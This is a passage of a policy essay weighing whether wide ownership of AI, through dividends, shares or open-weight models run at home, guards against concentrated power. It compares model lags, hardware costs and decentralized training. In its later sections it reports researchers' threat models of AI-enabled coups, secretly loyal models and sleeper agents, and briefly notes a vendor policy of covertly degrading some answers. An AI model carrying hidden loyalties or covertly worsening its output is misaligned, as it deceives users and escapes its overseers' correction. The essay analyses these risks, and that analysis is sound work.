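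The deals also linked property to political power. The lenders received the stakes before the 1996 presidential election but could sell them only afterwards, so they would probably lose everything if the Communist candidate won. Treisman doubts that President Yeltsin needed to buy their support, since they already had plenty of reasons to fear a Communist government. But the big owners clearly had influence later. From 2000 they controlled the main business lobby, which met President Putin regularly and sometimes drafted laws.

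### The Czech funds

About 8 million of the Czech Republic's 10.4 million people took part in its voucher privatization, and most exchanged their vouchers for shares in investment funds rather than selling them on the street. By April 1996 about 15 funds owned two thirds of all shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). Banks owned the funds and the state owned the banks, as Transitions Online observed, so the newly privatized companies may not have been fully private.

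Fund managers received a small percentage of the value of their holdings, which gave them little reason to spend years improving a company. They could make more by steering its contracts or assets to their own firms, a practice that became known as tunnelling. Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* found that ownership was already quite concentrated in 1996 and that the largest shareholder usually had the decisive say. *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) found that concentration had risen further by 1999 among every kind of owner except banks.

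Czech politics remained competitive, however, and voters elected a Social Democratic government in 1998, so concentrated share ownership does not always lead to concentrated political power. But the Czech experience does suggest that handing out shares is easier than protecting the people who own them. A ban on sales would have stopped people from trading their vouchers for vodka, but it would not have stopped managers from tunnelling. Australia's compulsory retirement funds have lasted much better. Workers generally cannot withdraw the money until they are older, and courts and regulators enforce the funds' duties to them. Gardels puts the funds' value at $4.2 trillion.

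### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans own their oil fund collectively, so they have no individual shares to sell cheaply. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. The government can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but it can spend the earnings. In 1980 legislators passed a plan to pay residents more the longer they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional. Since 1982 all eligible residents have received equal payments.

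The formula takes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of the result among eligible residents. For more than three decades legislators approved the money each year, and many Alaskans came to see the dividend as a right. In 2016, when the state faced large budget shortfalls, legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million, and each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

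One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without yearly approval. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution forbids dedicating state revenue to a special purpose, and the court held that its exception for the Permanent Fund covers money going into the fund but not income coming out. The dividend formula is still law, but payment depends on yearly legislation, which the governor can veto.

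Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2018 the state also began using the fund's earnings to balance its budget. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, compared with about $3,800 under the old formula, according to Fortune (2025). It was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, the Juneau Independent reported. In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified for $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Paying the full formula amount, about $3,650 each, would have cost $2.3 billion, according to an Alaska Legislature budget summary.

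Alaskans do not control the fund as shareholders, but they can vote, and politicians appear to respond to that. Since 2020, dividends have been larger in election years than in other years, according to the Chilkat Valley News. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, elected governor in 2026, plans to seek an amendment changing the rules for the fund. Keithley (2026) argues in *The fiscal amendment* that it should also protect the dividend, because an amendment covering only the fund would secure the government's revenue but not families' income.

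Alaska's record is much better than Russia's, since Alaskans have received a payment every year for more than four decades. But $1,000 a year is not enough to free anyone from depending on an employer, and neither would be the full amount under the formula. The constitution has protected the fund's principal, while politicians have cut the dividend by roughly half or more. Politicians could also cut the payments from a national AI fund if only an ordinary law protected citizens' right to its income.

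### Why landed aristocrats lost their dominance

Even if people received shares, kept them, and had courts that protected them, they could still lose influence as the economy changed. In most countries before the industrial revolution, a small landowning class held nearly all the capital and controlled the government. Landowners should have been in the best position to finance factories and railways, yet within a century or two they had lost most of their power. Some people conclude from this that owning capital will not keep humans in charge of an AI economy either.

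Land gave steady returns, but it stopped being the most valuable kind of capital as new industries grew much faster and mostly enriched newcomers. Landowners could have invested in these industries, but it was hard to know which firms would succeed, and many firms grew on their own profits without outside money. Modern investors have a similar problem. An index fund buys companies already on the stock market, so it misses most start-ups while they are growing fastest. Shareholders also know far less about a company than its managers do, and this gap could widen if AI systems ran the company.

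Small losses would also add up. If the original owners kept 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they kept only half each time, they would have less than 0.1% after ten. This calculation assumes that wealth only moves away from the original owners, but some of them start new companies or buy into them. Still, it is a good argument against granting shares only once. A levy that kept collecting shares from new companies as they grew, as Gardels proposes, would replace much of what people lost. Meade's property-owning democracy similarly relied on taxing each generation's inheritances.

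Critics reply that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others answer that this average leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, and neither side has figures for what became of the typical family. The surviving families' wealth is also weak evidence that they kept their power. Many British aristocrats still own large estates, but the House of Lords lost its power to block most legislation in 1911.

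A stronger reply is that AI systems might serve their owners in a way that tenants and industrialists never did. An aristocrat with a tenth of the country's capital would then, in effect, also have a tenth of its industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer, and his share need not shrink. But a company's executives and engineers decide how its AI behaves, and someone with a few shares has no direct say. Loyal AI could therefore protect the people who run the company and do little for small shareholders.

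Some people think losing relative power could be acceptable. Many aristocrats personally gained from industry, and their descendants have medicine and travel that no eighteenth-century lord could buy. This is a reasonable argument for accepting wealth without power, provided that those in power keep treating everyone else well.

### Could voters spread the gains anyway?

The aristocrats' decline is better news for anyone worried that a few people will own AI permanently, because even a class that owned nearly everything could not keep its position. Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about industrial capitalism in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). Marx expected industrialisation to push down wages and concentrate wealth and power until the system broke down. Instead, wages are far higher than they were in his time, inequality is lower and more people have political power. Goldstein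 and Salib attribute this to markets and democratic government, which together created growth and then the welfare state. Rockefeller and Carnegie dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates global markets today.

Competition reduced some of these fortunes, and governments broke up some of the companies. But breaking up a company does not necessarily spread its ownership. When the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, its shareholders received shares in the successor companies, and Rockefeller became richer as the prices of those shares rose.

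Goldstein and Salib also use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why elites agreed to share power. When a revolt seems likely, the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor know that the rich could cut the payments once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise of continued payments credible, because the vote is difficult to take back. This mechanism would weaken if rulers no longer needed people's work or feared their resistance. Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether the risk of revolution will fall.

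They also think citizens would keep some power in a state funded by taxes on AI. Oil monarchies can ignore their subjects because the state owns the oil and sells it abroad. If citizens owned the AI, the government would need their taxes, and citizens could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Trammell and Ho's switches are meant to provide the same power to withhold, but small shareholders could not stop production unless they won a vote or controlled the machines.

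Goldstein and Salib think wide ownership may not be necessary. If one private company owned all the AI labour, a democracy's voters could tax it heavily or take it over and share the proceeds. This assumes that the company would not already control the government, and that the government would pass on what it took. Russia's treatment of the oil company Yukos shows how the second assumption can fail. Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of Yukos through loans for shares and was the country's richest man when the authorities jailed him in 2003. Tax collectors then broke up Yukos, and most of its assets went to the state oil company Rosneft, not to the public that had once held the vouchers.

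## How much capability does a person get by running an AI model at home?

Taxes, funds and shares leave the AI itself with the companies that run it. Someone who downloads a model has their own copy of the AI, but its usefulness depends on their hardware and on how far the model trails closed ones. By most estimates, the best open-weight models were three to six months behind in 2026. Few people can run those models at home, and the ones that fit on a good laptop are considerably weaker.

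### Measuring the lag

Researchers use roughly the same method to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. They give both the same tests, then look up when a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because nobody released a better open model. The lag therefore falls with each major open release and climbs until the next one. At their own releases, Llama 3.1 405B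 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the last two years show no clear trend.

Epoch AI averages over these swings. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up even if it beats the closed model in only 5% of the statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may have widened a little.

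*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fitted trends to results from METR, an AI testing group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. By that estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla also estimates that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That seems unlikely, since Epoch's average moved the other way and Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

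### Why the scores can mislead

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were then among the strongest closed models. On Artificial Analysis's main index, it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides an independent check on these figures. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on rented servers and found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag is six months. The US government was then considering restrictions on Chinese models, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at its release.

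CAISI's results suggest why the two estimates differ. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and copies of the questions can end up in its training data. Epoch likewise found that open models tend to do worse on private tests. But PortBench is also a longer and harder task, and GPQA scores are already so high that a better model has little room to stand out, so tuning may explain only part of the difference.

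The gap between open and closed models may be wider than public tests can show, because the leading closed laboratories do not release all their best models. It also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag in hacking. Mozilla reports that when a model had to find several facts in a document of about a million tokens (word fragments), the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

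In other ways, the scores understate how useful open models are in practice. Mozilla points out that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve, so the lag matters mainly for tasks in between. CAISI tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, while paying customers get versions that may refuse some requests. And Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue soar, whereas they think nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for valuable work.

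A lag of a few months may hardly matter for routine work. For difficult work unlike the public tests, six months is probably a safer estimate of the lag than three or four.

### What fits on a home machine

These estimates are all for models running on data-centre chips. A home computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at reasonable speed. Developers usually release weights at 8 or 16 bits each, but users can compress them to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 120 billion weights needs about 60 GB of memory, and Z.ai's GLM-5, with 744 billion, needs about 372 GB.

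Several machines that went on sale in autumn 2026 can hold the smaller model. Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops and desktops have up to 128 GB of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. Prices started at $2,599 (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*). Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Max chip also goes up to 128 GB and starts at $2,499. The 128 GB versions of both cost more.

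The 744-billion-weight model needs a Mac Studio with the larger M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory, because 256 GB is too small. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) gives a starting price of $5,499 for the M5 Ultra machine with 96 GB, another $4,000 for 256 GB, and a late October release for the 512 GB version. Dent (2026), in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, tried an $11,299 version and thought the extra performance worth the money only for select buyers.

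| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Home machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized open model | 120 billion | 60 GB | A 128 GB laptop or Mac Studio |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 372 GB | One 512 GB Mac Studio |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 488 GB | One 512 GB Mac Studio, with almost nothing to spare |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | Two 512 GB Mac Studios |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three or four 512 GB Mac Studios |

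Apple lets owners link several Mac Studios and says that four can run from one wall socket. Four of the 512 GB machines would have enough memory to hold K3. Even the 256 GB version costs about $9,500, so the set would cost well over $38,000. A small firm or a club could afford that, but most households could not.

These figures are minimums, because the machine also needs memory for its operating system and for the text the model is working on, which can be long when the model works on a task for several hours. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, the precision Z.ai seems to use for its own customers. At 8 bits, a model of 744 billion weights would need 744 GB, more than any single home machine in the table has. So the home user gets a more compressed model than the one CAISI tested, and probably a slightly worse one.

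Someone with a 128 GB laptop gives up much more capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best-known model with about 120 billion weights, came out in August 2025. Epoch scores it at 140.8, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.2, about 17 points higher than gpt-oss-120b. That is twice the average gap between the best open and best closed models in early 2026. For gpt-oss-120b, these scores do not support the political scientist Stanger's description of a 120-billion-weight model as approaching frontier capability (Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*). Newer models of this size may do better.

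In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. In Mozilla's figures from September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. For comparison, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Claude Fable 5 in June.

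A person may also own the machine without controlling the AI on it. Nvidia and Microsoft designed RTX Spark for AI agents that run on the device. Stanger argues that moving an agent from the cloud to a laptop doesn't change who is in charge if the vendor writes the agent's permissions and can revise them. This applies to an agent that comes with the laptop. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them with software they choose avoids the problem, though that takes more skill.

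### One data centre and 3.8 million homes

Even an owner with an excellent model has only one machine to run it on. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built, was the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. About 3.8 million home machines would use that much power if each drew 250 watts while running a model.

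The 250 watts is an assumption. An American wall socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, so if four Mac Studios can share one, each can use at most about 450. Even at 450 watts, one data centre would use as much power as 2.1 million home machines. Comparing power also understates the data centre's advantage, because data-centre chips usually do more calculations per watt and run day and night, while a home machine sits idle most of the time.

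Whether millions of home machines could make up the difference depends on the job. Each can answer its own owner's questions without contacting the others, so 3.8 million of them can serve 3.8 million households at once. Training a new model is much harder to divide among them. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, its open model of January 2026. Stanger gives RTX Spark's speed as one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and at that rate the training would take one laptop about 184 years. Many machines would therefore have to adjust the same weights together and keep sending one another their changes.

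Home internet connections are too slow for people to train a large model together by exchanging full updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, as an example. After each training step, every machine would have to send and receive a 32-bit change for every weight, which takes about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 needed some 235,000 steps, so the training would take about 5,000 years.

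Researchers have found ways round much of this. One approach splits the model among the machines, so that none has to hold all of it. Another, DiLoCo, has each machine train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes, with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also send the changes in 4 bits instead of 32. In theory, DiLoCo and 4-bit changes together would cut the time spent sending data from 5,000 years to a little over one year. But DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more machines join. Going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one data centre for the same result.

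The largest models that developers had trained over the internet by the end of 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion weights but performs at about the level of an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. The largest network then active, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-weight model at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a frontier data centre. Prime Intellect used a central cluster instead for its later, larger project, INTELLECT-3. Compute for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the networks can gather enough hardware to catch up this decade.

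The same techniques also help the largest companies, which have fast private links between their sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a big firm's own data centres from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That is more than ten times the power of Colossus 2.

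### Who owns the compute

CSIS's figure of 71% for the five largest owners of AI compute comes from Epoch AI, which added up the chips held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024. Epoch converts different chips into a common unit, the Nvidia H100, according to their peak speed, so the total is a poor measure of how well each chip suits a given job. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but not Apple, so it excludes Mac Studios.

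The estimate also covers ownership rather than use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Control is therefore a bit less concentrated than ownership, since the two labs decide what runs on the chips they rent. But these labs, which develop two of the strongest closed models, depend on a few cloud companies. People who rent servers to run K3 are in much the same position, unless governments provide shared compute.

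### Relying on the publishers

Owning the weights frees people from one company's prices. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for the text its models produce by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, its customers could switch to another company that hosts the models or run them themselves.

People who run AI models at home still need somebody to publish the next model, because they lack the compute to train a successor and usually the training recipe too. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

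Most of the leading publishers of open-weight models are Chinese. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) describes the leading open models as mostly Chinese and urges other countries to develop their own. Its author has an interest in the argument because he works for Reflection, which signed the July open letter, but the usage figures support his description.

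People who run AI models at home have no say in whether companies keep publishing the weights, and companies can change their minds. In 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which was then among the strongest open models. Its Muse Spark of April 2026 scored higher than any open model then available, according to Epoch's data, but Meta offered it only as a service. Alibaba has published dozens of models but kept the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus private. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory did the opposite and returned to publishing weights in the summer of 2026.

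If Chinese companies alone stopped publishing models, owners would have to use American ones. The best American model in December 2026 was Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December and 177 days behind by Raschka's measure. Owners would fall about three months further behind, assuming Amazon kept publishing. Households would lose more because Ergo is too large to run on any single machine in the table above.

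If everyone stopped releasing open models, the ones people already had would still write, translate and program, though they would know nothing of later events unless their owners connected them to a search engine. They would also fall another month behind closed models every month. By Mozilla's figures, after a year without new releases, closed models would be able to handle tasks about eight times as long as open ones could, compared with 1.7 times in September 2026. An owner could accept this if an old model was good enough for their work, but it would be a serious problem for anyone competing with, or defending themselves against, people who had newer ones.

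Volunteers could try to train a replacement. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. Epoch calculates that Folding@home's peak computing power, kept up for 100 days, would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Even if training over home connections wasted five sixths of that, the rest would be about as much as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. A volunteer network on that scale might therefore produce a useful open model, perhaps a year or two behind the frontier. But nobody has yet gathered nearly that many machines to train AI, and the volunteers would also need good training data and skilled researchers.

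## Which ways of seizing or hoarding power would wide ownership block?

Someone who downloads a model in 2026 gets AI several months behind the best, can run it on a machine or two, and has no say over whether a better version follows. How well this protects them depends on who is trying to dominate them and how. Owning a model would do little against a president who had replaced the army with robots, but it could work quite well against a company that degrades its service.

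### Armies that obey one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots. They worry about AI workforces that obey a single leader, loyalties that developers secretly build into AI, and dangerous capabilities that only a few people can use.

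Coups now need willing soldiers. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely join a coup, and they expect their comrades to stay loyal too. A leader who had robots instead of soldiers would not need to persuade anyone. He could also replace civil servants, break a general strike with AI workers, and eventually do without the allies who had helped him.

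A seizure of power can begin without a plot. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask for military systems to follow his orders. Engineers then have to decide what a robot should do when an order breaks the law, and in a war the generals may deploy the robot before anyone has settled that question.

A citizen's own AI would do little against a leader's army of robots and drones. The leader wouldn't need anything citizens could withhold, and a model on a laptop can't stop a drone. Madison counted on citizens outnumbering soldiers, but the Forethought researchers think that by 2030 one company could run millions or billions of AI workers, if each needed about as much computation as a brain. Capable AI might help journalists and opposition politicians spot a dangerous procurement contract before the robots are delivered. But the researchers mostly propose rules for the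 army itself, such as requiring several officials to approve large operations, buying from more than one developer, and perhaps never letting autonomous weapons fire on the country's own citizens.

### Hidden loyalties

A developer could also train an AI that appears to serve its users while it works for somebody else. The Forethought researchers think a company's chief executive is best placed to do this. If obedient AI had replaced most of the staff, he could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next, until some of these models were running an army. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

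Ownership is more useful here, because anyone can examine an open-weight model. Forethought thinks a proper search for hidden goals requires access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and a record of every change to it. Developers usually publish only the weights, so an outside investigator can learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, but not enough for a thorough audit.

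Owners also have a fixed copy of the model. Forethought suggests that developers compute a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and store it in several places, so that people can check whether someone has tampered with the file. With an open-weight model, thousands of owners can run that check. The check would catch a change made after release but not a loyalty that the developer built in beforehand.

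The bigger limitation is that people probably can't inspect the model that threatens them, because a secretly loyal army would run on systems that the developer never published. And if a popular open-weight model did have a hidden loyalty, wide ownership would spread it to millions of homes and offices. The Forethought researchers mention foreign adversaries among those who might insert such a loyalty, and owners outside China have to consider that possibility while most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Several competing developers protect against hidden loyalties better than millions of copies of one model do, because developers with similar abilities can use their own systems to check each other's.

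### Exclusive access to dangerous capabilities

Wide ownership could do much more good if the danger is that a few people have AI nobody else can match. The Forethought researchers expect access to narrow as training costs rise and fewer developers can stay at the frontier. They also expect it to narrow inside each company, as managers restrict access to the riskiest models and AI replaces many of the researchers who now use them. A president or chief executive might then have far better political, legal and technical advice than the legislators, judges and officers who are supposed to restrain him. If everyone had the same help, they could keep one another in check.

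By that reasoning, companies should publish everything, and the researchers agree that this would do the most to prevent exclusive access. They don't recommend it, because terrorists, hostile governments and anyone plotting a coup would get the same tools. They prefer to decide separately for each capability.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons research and military systems | Not the public; several government bodies should oversee the work |
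| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public, wherever possible |

Where publication looks too risky, the researchers would give access to the developer's board, many of its employees, auditors, and legislators from more than one party. For general strategic skills, they would add journalists, academics, and officials of friendly governments. An open-weight release gives much broader access, because anyone who downloads the file gets everything the model can do. But a good general-purpose model already provides the skills they most want the public to have, such as legal analysis and political strategy.

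The capability lag weakens this protection. The Forethought researchers warn that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. They also point out that sharing a model does less good if only a few people have the compute to get the best out of it. Owners of open-weight models have both problems in 2026, so someone plotting to seize power from inside a leading company would have a newer model and far more machines to run it on. A legislature could still do better with an independent model six months behind than with no independent advice, and it can afford to rent hardware that a household cannot.

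### A supplier who refuses, changes or withdraws a service

People who rely on a closed model can lose it through a company's decision, without a coup. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, gives an example from 2026. Anthropic had a policy that let it quietly worsen some answers when a customer appeared to be using its product to train a competing model. Researchers objected that customers would not know, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the decision mattered less than Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

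Owning a copy of a model is a very good defence against someone else controlling it, because nobody else can change the file and the owner decides what the model may refuse. People who have to rent hardware to run a large model are less secure, but they can move the same file from one hosting company to another.

Owning a copy of an open model can protect people who rarely use it. A business can buy the best closed model and keep an open one in reserve, much as Jefferson's farmers could fall back on home-woven cloth. Because the business could switch, its supplier has a reason to treat it fairly. This won't protect customers who need frontier models, since the open model is several months behind and may not be able to do hard tasks.

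A government that wanted to handicap its critics could press a few companies to cut off their access to AI. The Trump administration's move against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly an official demand can take effect, although the stated reason was security. Officials could also pressure hosting companies, so critics who run a model on their own machines would be best protected.

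### Rulers who no longer need people

Power could also concentrate without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments treat people decently partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxes, so it gains from schools and thriving businesses. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, so it can't go too far in mistreating their families. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

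AI could end the government's need for its citizens' taxes and service, and might also let the government break up protests before they began. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

This account suggests another reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies decades after their land reforms. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the change partly to rulers' need to invest in an educated workforce. That fits the history better than the idea that small farms made people free, since the pressure for democracy came mostly from the towns.

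*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that gets its income from AI with one that gets it from oil. Rulers who live on natural resources have little financial reason to invest in the population. Yet such countries turn out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

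Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Norway also shares its oil wealth widely, through a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Another study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. People without economic leverage have therefore done well where their rulers feared them or where they could vote their rulers out. Drago and Laine expect fear of revolt to fade, because a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones could crush an uprising.

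The forecast is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil is also weak because rulers can sell oil to foreigners, whereas an AI company needs customers who can pay for what it makes, and American households now account for about 70% of US spending. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could increasingly trade with one another and leave ordinary consumers out.

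Owning a copy of a model would not restore citizens' lost leverage, because rulers would have AI of their own. Citizens would have something to withhold only if they owned machines that the government depended on for its income. Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason to prefer ownership to government payments, which is that people who lived on public money would depend on the state. That would give the state leverage over them, much like the leverage Mexico's ruling party had over farmers who needed its credit and fertiliser.

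Drago and Laine place more hope in the years before AI can do everything. They want tools that make people better at their jobs, so that workers and small firms can build savings and expertise while employers still need them. Open-weight models could help by making such tools cheap to build and hard to take away. But this period may be short. In April 2025, Drago and Laine calculated from METR's data that AI would need almost seven years to do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. The data then showed task lengths doubling about every seven months. Mozilla later put the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which would shorten the estimate to a little over five years.

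### The case for wide ownership

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, opposes concentrated control of AI no matter who holds it. In *All Watched Over*, on his blog Windows on Theory, he recalls that computers in the 1960s were huge, expensive machines that many on the left associated with the military. A group of Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could be a tool of liberation, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak wants people to make a similar choice about AI. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence," including the government, safety-minded laboratories and the AI itself.

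He admits that the risks are real. But he notes that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy years and the terrorists of the years before Edward Snowden's leaks were real too, and Americans later decided they had given up too much freedom to fight them. He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not the virtue of its presidents. He also doubts that anyone can centralise AI for safety and share it out later. Drago and Laine make the same point with Lenin's dictatorship, which was meant to be temporary but never dissolved itself and gave Stalin his powers.

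Konwinski is more worried about who gets to do research. When a few companies hold the best models, scientists need permission to study them, and he thinks safety depends on many people looking for mistakes. The internet stayed open because engineers chose to publish protocols that anyone could use. He asks for something similar in AI, a well-funded "research commons" supported by universities, companies and governments, but he rejects openness at all costs.

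Microsoft and the other signatories of July's open letter make an engineering argument: outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, and if everyone relies on a few such models, one breach or fault can affect them all. The Forethought researchers, who do not favour releasing everything, also use the phrase "single point of failure", but about a national AI project. Such a project would leave the government and army dependent on one supplier, and any flaw or hidden loyalty would be in every system. These are good arguments for having many suppliers, but they don't by themselves show that households need to own the weights.

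Drago and Laine offer the best historical parallel, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were excellent but the metal was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron let rulers arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Open weights are like iron in that copies cost almost nothing, but AI as a whole still looks a good deal like bronze because the chips that run the models are expensive and come from a few companies.

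These advocates can promise independence most confidently. Their case is much weaker if owners need to withhold something or fight. Personal computers let people write, publish and start businesses without asking anyone, but did not make governments depend on computer owners. Barak himself concedes that AI is moving towards larger and more expensive systems, the reverse of what happened to computers in the 1970s. Wide ownership may do more for political voice.

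### A political assistant for everyone

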